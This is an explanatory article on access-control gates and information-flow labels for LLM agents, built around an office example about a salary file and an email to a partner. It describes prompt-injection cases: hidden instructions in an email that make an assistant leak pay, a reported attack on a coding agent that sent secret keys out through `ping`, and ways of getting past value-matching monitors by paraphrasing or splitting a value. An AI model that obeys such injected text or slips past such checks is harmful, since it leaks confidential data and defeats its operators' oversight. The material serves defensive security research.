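# Attribute-based gates and information-flow control for LLM agents: what each can guarantee about data lineage

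## Access control, information flow and the agent loop

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model act through software tools, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a function that sends email. An agent often handles confidential and public material in the same session, so its operator needs a way to keep the confidential material from leaving through a tool meant for the public material. Computer security has two old families of methods for this. Access control decides whether a party may perform a given operation on a given resource. Information-flow control (IFC) attaches labels to data and enforces rules on where that data, and anything derived from it, may go. The two differ most in what they can establish about data lineage, the record of where a piece of data came from and the steps it went through.

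### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run the same loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it for the company's coding agent, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give it in general form:

1. The software around the model assembles a context, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
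2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, with arguments that the model chooses.
3. If the model requested a tool, the surrounding software runs it.
4. The software appends the tool's result to the context and returns to step 2.

The model never runs anything itself, so a check can go between steps 2 and 3. A gate is a component at that point, outside the model, that allows, alters or refuses a tool call before it runs. Operators cannot rely on the tools to do this checking. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling external tools. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which exposed tools with no authentication.

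At every turn, the software converts the whole conversation into a single string and feeds it to the model, so anything in the conversation can affect any part of the next tool call. Costa and colleagues therefore treat the model as a function that takes the entire message history and returns the next tool call or answer.

For example, a manager, Maya, asks her AI office assistant about her team's pay, and it opens a confidential salary file that only she and Tom, the head of payroll, may read. Later in the same session, she asks it to send current prices to Lena, who works for a partner company and is on the list of approved recipients. The assistant opens a public price list and proposes a call to its email tool with Lena's address and a message body. Both files were in the model's context when it wrote the body, so the body may include a salary as well as prices.

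An attacker could bring that about by prompt injection, planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models inherently do not distinguish instructions from data. It suggests thinking of the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse into misusing its authority.

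Even without an attacker, models misread requests and make calls nobody wanted. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that a separate problem would remain even with a perfect defence against injection. In Tallam's example, two agents retrieve data from different datasets and a third combines the results for a user. Someone still has to decide whether that user may see the combination, which can reveal things that neither dataset reveals alone.

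### Attribute-based access control

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-162, gives the standard definition of attribute-based access control (ABAC). It describes a method that grants or denies each request by checking attributes against a policy. The attributes belong to the subject (whoever makes the request), the object (whatever the subject wants to act on) and the circumstances, such as the time of day or the current threat level. The subject can be software acting for a person, so an agent can be a subject.

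Their sample rule lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. The hospital gives Nancy Smith the attributes "nurse practitioner" and "cardiology" when it hires her, and whoever creates a folder of heart patients' records marks it as such. When she opens the folder, the system allows it because her attributes and the folder's satisfy the rule. A cardiology nurse practitioner hired next month gets the same access with no change to the rule or the folder. Older schemes are special cases in which an access control list tests a single attribute, identity, and role-based access control tests a role.

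The two main components are the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns a decision, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in front of the resource and enforces that decision. They can run on different machines. A third component, the policy information point, supplies the attributes the decision requires. In an agent, the enforcement point is the gate between steps 2 and 3 of the loop.

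Maya's company might have a rule that an assistant acting for a manager may send email to any approved partner. For the email to Lena, the decision point looks up Maya's job, the name of the tool and Lena's status. All three match the rule, so the email goes out whatever its body contains.

An ABAC rule could include a condition such as "the body contains no confidential data", since Hu and colleagues stress that only the rule language and the richness of the available attributes limit what ABAC can express. But the rule needs an attribute to check. Their guide requires an organisation to capture attributes each time anyone creates or modifies a document, and nobody has assigned any to the email body, which is a new document. The tool call also doesn't record which files the model drew on.

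### Labels, lattices and joins

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) starts from the fact that the access control mechanisms of the time governed immediate access to an object but not where the information could travel afterwards. Myers and Liskov (1997) raised the same problem in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*. A person who lets someone else read a file has no control over how the reader passes the contents on.

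Denning's remedy was to give every object a security class, here called a label, and to state which labels may flow into which. The join, written ⊔, combines the labels of several inputs into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. When a program writes a value computed from several inputs, the join of the inputs' labels must be allowed to flow into the destination's label. A set of labels with this structure forms a lattice.

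The smallest useful lattice has two labels, public and confidential, and forbids only the flow of confidential information into a public object. Joining two labels gives public if both are public and confidential otherwise.

Denning derives the lattice from consistency requirements. For example, if the rules let a program copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, they must also allow a direct copy from *a* to *c*. Otherwise, a program could carry out a forbidden transfer in two legal steps. The lattice also saves work, since a mechanism can join all the sources once and test the result against the destination, with the same outcome as testing every source separately.

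Two labels are too coarse for an office, where different people may read different files. A richer lattice uses as its label the set of people who may read the data, and there the join is the intersection of the reader sets. Suppose the assistant also holds a draft contract that Maya and Lena may read. Text that draws on both the salary file and the contract gets the label

{Maya, Tom} ⊔ {Maya, Lena} = {Maya, Tom} ∩ {Maya, Lena} = {Maya}.

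Tom may not see the contract and Lena may not see the salaries, so only Maya may see both. The set of permitted readers shrinks as data accumulates, and a smaller set is a stricter label.

Integrity labels mirror confidentiality labels and record how far data can be trusted. Trusted data joined with untrusted data is untrusted. If the label lists possible writers instead, the join is the union of the sets, because anyone who could have written to either input could have influenced the result. An agent needs confidentiality labels to limit where the salary file can go, and integrity labels to limit what a stranger's web page can make the assistant do. Costa and colleagues use both and give an example policy for each: a consequential tool call may run only if its label is trusted, and data may go out only to people in its reader set. They point out that the reader-set policy alone does not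 stop prompt injection, because hostile text can still provoke a call. It does limit the damage, since the call cannot send data to anyone outside the reader set.

For the email to Lena, the IFC check compares the recipient with the body's reader set. The price list is public, so its reader set includes everyone.

| What the body draws on | ABAC rule: is Lena an approved recipient? | IFC rule: is Lena in the body's reader set? |
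| --- | --- | --- |
| Price list only | Yes, send | Yes, everyone is; send |
| Price list and salary file | Yes, send | No, only Maya and Tom are; refuse |

If labels could only become stricter, they would eventually stop all useful work, so practical systems add declassification, an authorised decision to loosen a confidentiality label so that data can be released. Myers and Liskov let each owner of data loosen only that owner's part of the label. In their medical example, researchers run patient data through a statistics package that has its own private database. At first, only the package's makers can read the result, because they are the only party that both owners allow as readers. The makers then lift their own restriction so that the researchers can read it too, while the researchers' restriction on the patient data stays in force.

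### What the model drew on

The table assumes that we know which data the body draws on. A compiler or interpreter can track this in an ordinary program by following each assignment, but a language model has no assignments to follow, so Costa and colleagues cautiously give the model's output the join of the labels of everything in its input. The join over everything the model has read so far is the context label. The salary file has been in Maya's session since the morning, so the context label is {Maya, Tom}, and the check refuses even an email that contains only public prices. This is overtainting, in which the system treats data as coming from a source that did not influence it and a legitimate action fails.

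Denning described an early relative of this method, used in two systems of the 1970s. Each process had a clearance and could read only objects at or below it and write only to objects at or above it. This prevented forbidden flows, because data passing through a process could only move to objects at the same level or higher. The method had the same drawback, since the check ignored which inputs an output depended on.

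Even for conventional code, a check that catches every forbidden flow must also reject some safe programs. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, show that no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever produce a forbidden flow, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. Their compile-time check therefore covers every flow that the program text specifies, whether or not it can happen. For example, it rejects a program that copies secret data only if *x* is both zero and not zero, even though that copy can never run.

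### Explicit and implicit flow

A copied salary is an explicit flow: the content itself moves from the file to the email. Data can also leak when nothing copies it. Denning and Denning's example is a two-line program in which *x* is either 0 or 1:

y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0

At the end, *y* equals *x*, although no statement copied *x* into *y*. When *x* is 1, the second assignment does not run, and its absence reveals *x*. This is an implicit flow, in which the secret determines which action happens without appearing in the action.

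Agents easily produce implicit flows because they choose their next action based on what they have read. Suppose someone tells the assistant to send Lena the price list today if Tom earns more than a certain sum, and otherwise on Monday. A check on the email's body would correctly pass it, because the body contains only public prices. But anyone who knows the instruction can tell from the date whether Tom earns more than that sum.

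Costa and colleagues argue that to block implicit flows too, a system would essentially have to forbid every call that may write to a place outsiders can observe after any call that may have read a secret. Their system, FIDES, guarantees only the absence of forbidden explicit flows. They say that web browsers and TaintDroid, an earlier tracking system, make the same compromise.

### Complete mediation and lineage

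Every guarantee of either kind depends on complete mediation, which means that every relevant read and write passes through the enforcing component. This is hard to arrange for agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that one action by an agent can set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services. Suppose the assistant also has a tool that fetches web pages. It can put a salary into the web address it requests, and that request discloses the salary to the site's owner without passing through a gate on the email tool. The fetch tool is therefore both a source, a place where data enters the agent, and a sink, a tool through which data leaves or takes effect.

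IFC also requires mediation of what the assistant reads. If the assistant can open the salary file by a route that attaches no label, the figures enter the context as though they were public, and every label join computed from then on is wrong. The ABAC rule about approved partners would produce the same decision as before, because it never depended on what the assistant had read.

Even a correct label does not record a text's full lineage. The label {Maya} is enough to decide who may receive a text, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the text came from the salary file and the contract or from a note that only Maya could read to begin with. Provenance-based access control evaluates policy over an object's history, not only its current label. Wei and Xiong say that research on agents has not yet fully absorbed this line of work. For the email to Lena, the history would include the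 files that went into the body and the model query that turned them into prose.

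## Why a tool call does not show where its data came from

Suppose the price list gives €4,200 as the price of an annual licence, and the salary file gives the same amount as the monthly pay of Tom, the head of payroll. Lena emails to ask what a licence costs, and Maya tells the assistant to answer her. In one run, the assistant opens the price list and proposes an email to Lena whose whole body is "4,200". In another run, Lena's message ends with a hidden instruction to quote the head of payroll's monthly pay instead. The assistant opens the salary file and proposes the same email.

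We call these the price run and the salary run. The tool calls in the two runs are identical, and so are Maya's request, her job, the tool's name and Lena's status as an approved partner. A gate that decides from the call and its attributes computes a function G(call, attributes), so it makes the same decision in both runs. Allowing the email leaks Tom's pay in the salary run, and refusing it blocks a legitimate email in the price run.

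A more complex rule can't solve this problem, and neither can more attributes of Maya, Lena or the tool, because those are the same in both runs. Making the gate's decision random doesn't help either. A gate that refuses such emails with probability *p* wrongly refuses the price with probability *p* and leaks the salary with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to one. A gate that removes the number does so in both runs, so it removes the price as well as the salary.

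The matching figures are a coincidence. If they differed, a gate with its own copy of the salary file could search the email for figures from that file, though this approach has problems, discussed below. A gate without that copy still couldn't identify the source, since "4,350" doesn't show which file it came from either.

Several papers on agents make parts of this argument. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls a policy stateless if it depends only on what arrives with the request. A rule that denies any transfer above 10 credits is stateless, because the amount is in the call, but a rule about the total of earlier transfers is not. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that role-based and attribute-based access control both evaluate each request in isolation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example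 of an email call that may be safe when the body depends only on a public document and unsafe when it depends on a sensitive file and an untrusted document. The call alone doesn't always show which case applies.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published proof. It also compares two runs. In the first, which is harmless, the user names the recipient of an email and a web page supplies the body. In the second, which is an attack, the web page supplies both. A monitor that makes one decision about the whole call, based on whether any argument depends on the web, must either block the first run or allow the second. The paper proposes judging each argument separately, so that a web page may supply the body but not the recipient.

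That proof concerns a different gap, though, because their monitor receives the origin of every argument as an input, and Maya's gate lacks this information. Their system made no errors on 17 scenarios when it was given the correct origins. When it had to infer the origins for 20 real MCP tools, it got 77.4% of the origins right.

### When both files are in the context

The price run and the salary run still differ in which file the assistant opened, so a gate that recorded reads could tell them apart. Now suppose that both runs have both files and the hidden instruction in context, in the same order. Models usually choose their output partly at random, so the model may copy the licence price in one run and Tom's pay in the other. A complete log of tool calls and results would be identical for the two runs, which would differ only in the computation inside the model.

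This is why the model's output gets the context label. A looser label that ignored the restrictions on one message would be wrong if the model had copied that message into its output, and nothing outside the model shows that it didn't. The join of all the input labels is therefore the loosest label that is safe whatever the model does. With that label, the check refuses to send "4,200" to Lena in either run.

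Palumbo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different method. Their monitor treats the model as a black box and records which events happened before which. If the agent observed a file before it proposed an email, the monitor counts the email as possibly dependent on the file.

The model may well not have used the salary file on a given call, and a method that could establish this would justify a looser label, but no such method exists yet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes propagating labels through language models as an open problem, and says that for now one can only assume the output carries the union of the input labels. It calls the consequence label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

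The paper suggests three lines of research. One would replace yes-or-no labels with measurements of how much information an output carries about each input. Another would remove or alter an input and measure how the distribution of the model's actions shifts. A third would look inside the model for an algorithm that serves as a proxy for its behaviour, then track labels through that algorithm. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one input, because the context is a single stream of tokens. Dividing it by message or by source website would be practical.

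In the meantime, people who build these systems use the join. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls it the default and a conservative over-approximation. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a programming library whose "floating current label" summarises everything the computation has observed so far. *SPA* (2026) applies the join even to an isolated model that cannot call tools, so that model's output inherits the labels of its inputs and of whatever determined that the step would run. Otherwise, an attacker could strip the label from hostile text by getting the isolated model to rewrite it.

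*Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that keeps one label for itself and all the programs it starts, and acknowledges that this can cause overtainting. The shell's handling of agents with and without IFC is directly relevant to drop-in gates. An agent with IFC can pass its context label to the shell. An agent without IFC has no context label, so the shell uses a fixed label from its configuration, which someone has to choose before the session starts, without knowing what the agent will read.

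### What a run-time monitor can enforce

The difficulty is older than language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class, and so does a gate on tool calls. Such a mechanism has only the steps so far of a single execution to go on. Schneider showed that any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

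1. It must be possible to judge each execution by itself, without reference to other executions.
2. An acceptable execution must be acceptable at every point along the way. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Access control is one, because a violation is visible as soon as the program attempts an operation without the necessary rights. Information flow fails the first condition, because whether information flows from *x* to *y* in one execution depends partly on the values that *y* takes in other possible executions.

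In Maya's example, if we change Tom's pay in the file to €4,300 and repeat both runs with the same random choices inside the model, the price run still produces "4,200", but the salary run now produces "4,300". The original salary run is a leak because its email would have been different if the salary had been different. A gate checking the original run cannot make this comparison because it has no access to the run with the changed salary.

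Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general theory of such policies. Many familiar policies are properties of a trace, the record of one execution. A hyperproperty is a property of the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Their leading example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what people without clearance observe. In its original form, for a system with a set of traces T, it says:

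for every trace t in T, there is a trace t′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events.

No single trace can satisfy or violate this policy, because whether t is acceptable depends on whether t′ exists. For a related policy, showing a violation takes at least two traces, which look the same to an outsider at first and later look different.

They also describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A system that always outputs the secret bit violates that policy, but someone who sees a single 0 cannot tell which of the two systems produced it.

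For an ordinary program, there is a way to check two runs at once. An analyst joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, gives both the same public inputs and different secrets, and proves that the public outputs always agree. This requires the program's code. A language model that samples its output adds a further complication, because two runs can differ by chance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, therefore state noninterference for agents in terms of probabilities. Write E(c, s) for the probability distribution of everything the agent sends out when its context is c and the secret in it is s. The requirement is

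d(E(c, s₀), E(c, s₁)) ≤ δ for every context c and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁,

where d measures the distance between two distributions and δ is a small tolerance. Li and colleagues use this as a yardstick. Their own system is a gate that checks each call just before it runs, and they say plainly that it does not establish noninterference at any δ.

A monitor can still be useful against leaks. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy, which rules out the flow along with some harmless behaviour. The standard example forbids any message after a file read, and a monitor can enforce it with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In Maya's office, once the assistant had opened the salary file, the equivalent policy would refuse every call whose effects anyone other than Maya and Tom could observe.

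Whether a run follows this rule depends only on that run, so a gate that sees every read and every call can enforce it. The rule even stops implicit flows, such as the email whose date depends on Tom's pay, because that email would come after the read on either date. Costa and colleagues declined to impose this blanket ban. Under it, Lena gets no prices from that session. Schneider notes that, in the extreme case, a stricter policy can permit nothing and still count as enforcing the original one.

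*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines Schneider's account by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A gate can prevent an email from being sent. It can also observe that Maya has pasted a salary table into the chat, if the agent's software reports the paste. The gate can neither prevent nor observe the model's choice of which figure to copy into the email.

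### Flow rules written as ABAC

These objections apply to a particular set of attributes rather than to ABAC itself. In *Security theory for data flow and access control*, Logrippo (2025) writes a complete flow policy as a single ABAC rule. Each entity has a label listing the entities whose data may reach it, and the policy information point stores the labels as attributes. The gate grants a request to move data from *x* to *y* only if *y*'s label includes everything in *x*'s label.

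In Logrippo's example, a company has two analysis centres, A1 and A2, that must not see each other's results. Each centre's label contains its own name but not the other's. Neither label includes the other, so the rule blocks transfers in both directions, including indirect transfers through other departments.

Logrippo's labels, however, describe what an entity may ever receive, which makes them a poor fit for an assistant. The assistant can open the salary file only if its label includes the file. Lena's label does not include it, so the gate would then refuse every email from the assistant to her, even in sessions when nobody has opened the file. To read salaries in one session and write to Lena in another, the assistant needs a label that starts low and rises with each read.

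Logrippo also argues, against Denning, that labels need not form a lattice. A join of A1 and A2 would be a label for someone who may know both centres' results, and the company forbids anyone from knowing both. Leaving out the join makes sense for departments, but an assistant that reads from both centres needs a label for whatever it writes next. If no such label exists, the gate has to refuse the second read.

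The rule takes one line to write, but keeping the attributes accurate is hard. Some component has to observe every read and update the session's label before the next call. A gate in front of the tools can do this for files the assistant opens through a tool, but it misses text that Maya pastes into the chat and passages that the agent's software loads into the context from memory or a document index.

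The labels also have to persist from one step to the next. If the assistant saves notes on the salary file today and reopens them tomorrow, the notes must still have the salary file's label, which is why *Flowsh* stores labels for files after the command that wrote them has ended. When Fan and colleagues stopped their system from tracking origins across steps, the share of attacks it blocked in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%. The attacks that got through passed web text through an intermediate tool, whose output then looked like ordinary tool output.

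Logrippo also leaves security specialists to decide which operations count as moving data, which is a large exception for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many shell commands but not for `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. A malicious instruction in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. When the computer looked up that address on the internet, the lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

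Low-level tools make the classification even harder. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that checks on tool calls can leave gaps. Their example is a browser agent whose tools are clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is close to meaningless because the same click may open a menu or submit a form. They favour a design that checks the resulting web requests instead.

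### Searching the arguments for known values

A gate might search each outgoing call for the salaries, which the operator has registered as sensitive values, without tracking lineage. This requires no change to the agent, and it works even when the gate did not detect the agent reading the salaries.

PACE, the gate that Li and colleagues built, includes a search of this kind. Because a plain text search would miss a salary in a different encoding, PACE works through a fixed family Ψ of re-encodings, each a deterministic way to rewrite a value:

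match(y, x) = 1 if and only if, for some ψ in Ψ, ψ(x) occurs in y,

where x is a registered value and y is the argument, after PACE has put it into a standard form for that encoding. A match marks the argument as carrying protected data.

Li and colleagues call this a bounded approximation and say it does not cover paraphrase, translation or fragmentation. Tom's pay, for example, could appear as "a little over four thousand", as "viertausendzweihundert", or as a "4" in the subject line and "200" in the body. A language model produces any of these on request, so an attacker who knows about the search can ask for one.

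*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) extends the search to derived values. If the operator has registered a calculation that turns a customer's income into another value, the monitor can block that value in a marketing call even when the income itself does not appear. The operator has to register each calculation in advance, and the paper states that arbitrary paraphrases and unregistered computations escape the detector. For example, the detector would miss "Tom earns about twice what Lena's manager does" unless the operator had registered that comparison.

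The search also fails on the example that opened this section. "4,200" matches Tom's registered pay in both runs, so the gate blocks the licence price along with the salary. If the operator exempts figures that also appear in public documents, the gate lets both through. Short, common values such as prices, dates and first names will often match unrelated data by coincidence. Value matching works much better for long random values, such as passwords and access keys, which almost never do.

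A refusal can reveal the secret. Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant send Lena a series of emails, each containing a different round figure between €3,000 and €6,000. The gate blocks the email that matches Tom's pay, so Lena can infer his salary from the missing figure. Li and colleagues acknowledge more generally that observable refusals can still leak information. The blanket ban on emails after a read avoids this leak because it refuses every email, whatever the salary is.

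PACE does stop most attacks in its own tests, but mainly by means other than the value search. It tests its components separately on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections, using one Qwen model. Without any defence, 37.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8% of its tasks. With only the component that checks whether a call's effects lie within what the user asked for, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 64.6% of its tasks. The component that includes the value search cuts off calls reachable from untrusted or protected data. Used alone, it also stopped every attack, but task completion fell to 13.6%.

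Even without lineage, a gate can do a good job of checking a tool call against the user's request, and that check would stop the assistant from emailing a stranger. But Maya asked the assistant to email Lena in both runs. To tell the two emails apart, PACE would have to trace where the "4,200" came from, and its guarantee about data paths covers only values that the surrounding software passes along itself. Li and colleagues exclude from that guarantee any strings that the model has recomposed, which make up most of what an assistant writes in an email.

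## An attribute-based gate in front of an agent's tools

A gate can keep an assistant out of the payroll system even if the gate cannot trace a salary figure. Many operators try to restrict access by telling the model in the prompt which tools it may use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how often models break such instructions and built a gate to replace them.

### Filtering tools by attribute

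Uppala's gate is a proxy, a server between the agent and its MCP tools that handles all the traffic between them. An administrator tags each tool with one or more attributes, such as "payments", "messaging" or "analytics". Each agent carries a signed token stating its role, and a policy file lists the attributes that each role may use. The proxy applies the policy twice:

1. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only those with at least one permitted attribute. Descriptions of the others never enter the model's context.
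2. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tool's attributes again. A model can name a tool that isn't on its list, because it made up the name or because injected text supplied it, and this check stops the call.

Neither check looks at the arguments. If Maya's assistant may use messaging tools, the proxy will pass an email to anyone.

Uppala tested the design on a registry of 507 tools and 200 tasks, each designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some tasks name the forbidden operation, some only imply it, some start with a harmless request, and in some the user claims authority. For example, a self-described finance chief orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. The models had 71 to 182 tools to choose from. In the prompted condition, the system prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade the rest. The table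 gives the share of tasks on which each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best. Without guidance, Haiku chose a forbidden tool on 96% of those tasks, and the allowlist reduced this to 22%.

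The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. The figures for prompting probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to call some tool on every task, and a real agent can decline. In a second test, the models could decline and received 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt, Haiku made no tool call on 99% of them, the same as with the proxy. Llama declined 13% with the prompt and 29% with the proxy, and Qwen declined 35% and 86%. Newer models may obey an allowlist more reliably, but an operator can't know in advance that a given model will. The proxy's zeros don't depend on the model.

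In a further test on 140 legitimate requests, the proxy did not refuse any permitted calls. But hiding tools changed how well the models chose among the rest. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the prompt alone to 82.1% with tools hidden, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%.

Uppala measured a median time of 1.5 milliseconds to return a filtered tool list, with 99% of requests taking under 4.5 milliseconds. A database lookup took nearly all of that time, and the authorisation step took about 0.002 milliseconds. The test ran on a single machine, so a real network would add to these times, but a model call typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds.

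The threat model assumes that the token issuer is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. It excludes stolen signing keys and malicious tool descriptions. It also excludes delegation to an agent with broader permissions, so an assistant barred from payments might still get a refund issued by asking a payments agent.

### A policy for the salary file

To control who receives an email, a gate has to check arguments too. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, can express such rules. Here is a policy for Maya's office in Cedar, with shortened names:

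```
// 1. Staff with pay access may open the salary file.
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_file", resource)
when { principal.getTag("pay_access") == "yes"
       && context.input.file == "salaries.xlsx" };

// 2. Managers may email approved partners.
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { principal.getTag("job") == "manager"
       && ["lena@partner.example"].contains(context.input.to) };

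// 3. Nobody may email the salary file as an attachment.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.input has attachment
       && context.input.attachment == "salaries.xlsx" };
```

The principal is the user for whom the assistant acts, and `context.input` holds the arguments of the call. According to AWS documentation, Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. The office would therefore need another rule to let the assistant open the price list.

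Suppose the assistant proposes an email to Lena with the body "4,200" and no attachment. The gate reads Maya's job from her login token and the recipient from the call. Rule 1 concerns a different tool. Rule 2 matches and rule 3 does not, so the email goes out.

Now suppose the assistant proposes the same email with the salary file attached. Rule 2 still matches, but so does rule 3, and the gate blocks the call.

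The policy stops the file but not its contents. Rule 2 allows Tom's pay typed into the body, just as it allows the licence price. A copy of the file saved as "summary.xlsx" would also pass, because rule 3 checks only the file name.

A gate also enforces its rules exactly as written, including any mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* aims to limit refunds to $500 or less, but its sample rule requires an amount below 500. A gate with that rule would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

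### Limiting what a call returns

A gate can also act on a tool's reply before the model reads it. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that can narrow a query, cap the number of records returned, drop whole records, remove fields and mask text. The data owner sets the maximum that any agent may receive, and a second policy for each agent can reduce it. They prove that, under stated conditions, the second policy can never raise that maximum and the order of the rules makes no difference.

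In Maya's office, the owner of the salary file could have the gate return only the rows for the user's own team. Tom, who heads payroll, is not on Maya's team, so his pay would never enter the context, and the assistant couldn't copy it even if it followed the hidden instruction to quote it. This is the closest such a gate comes to a guarantee about lineage. It can rule out that "4,200" was copied from Tom's row, as long as the assistant had no other way to read that row, but it can't establish where the number came from. Maya also can't use the assistant to look up Tom's pay, even though she is allowed to open the file herself. Her own team's salaries still enter the context, and the gate can't track where they go after that.

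Millstone and colleagues ran 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. Using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, they compared agents with six written data-handling rules in the prompt to agents with the same rules plus the gate. A run failed if protected data entered the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. The gate cut failures from 57.6% of runs to 0.2%. With each family of scenarios weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points.

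The written rules mostly changed what the agents disclosed in their final answers. They cut exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% of runs to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the context in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules and none with the gate. Once the model has read a value, it can leave it out of one answer and still include it in a later call, such as one that sends an email.

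In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on calls and records prevented failure in only 46.7% of runs, because a permitted record can contain a secret field. Also removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and adding masking and limits on writing raised it to 100%.

Agents completed 60.9% of tasks with the gate and 79.1% without it. Some of this drop was intended, since the policy was meant to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. Agents completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks where the gate was meant to trim the data and let the work continue. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work.

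Some protected information still got out. In four runs, the answer contained an exact email address that had never entered the context. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another run, the gate masked the email field, but the agent could still search on it and see how many rows matched. It found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". Millstone and colleagues therefore claim only that a removed value is absent from the reply, not that it had no influence on anything else the agent did.

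This kind of gate also needs a description of how each reply is structured. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared an output format. For the rest, someone has to write the description and keep it up to date.

### How often a gate is wrong

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate for the commands that an agent runs on a Linux computer. Software first turns each command into a structured description of the operation, the files it affects and the program it uses. The gate then allows the command, denies it or refers it to a human.

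The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed test table correctly. Because Jing wrote both the gate and the tests, Jing also measured what the tests would miss by introducing 50 faults into the gate. The tests caught 46. One of the four they missed involved a list of privileged tools that omitted `su`, the command for switching to another user's account.

Jing then ran 65 scripts with and without the gate. The gate reduced the number of scripts with effects that the policy forbids from 25 to zero, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. These runs blocked only the commands that the gate denied. The gate also returned "ask" for comment lines at the top of the scripts, so blocking those too would have stopped all eight harmless scripts.

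In a larger set of 216 commands, adapted from an earlier Windows benchmark, the gate wrongly allowed 30. Jing traced 20 of these to errors in adapting the tests and 10 to differences in how the two systems protect files. Only those 10 could be blind spots in the gate. An earlier version of the gate had wrongly allowed 42. When that version could not parse a malformed command, it found no target file and so allowed the command. The current version refuses such commands.

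The gate's design imposes two limits. The gate models only files, so it cannot represent the effect of a network request. It also evaluates each command in a sequence separately. If one command changes the list of folders where the computer looks for programs and the next runs a program by name, the gate does not use the first command to determine which program the second will run. In Maya's office, a gate with this limit would evaluate "open the salary file" and "email Lena" separately and permit both.

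### Gates in commercial use

Microsoft describes the same limit in its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gate for MCP that was in public preview in April 2026. The toolkit checks each call against fixed rules but does not yet detect when a series of permitted calls together does harm. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, a threat that Uppala's proxy excludes, and inspects replies before the agent receives them.

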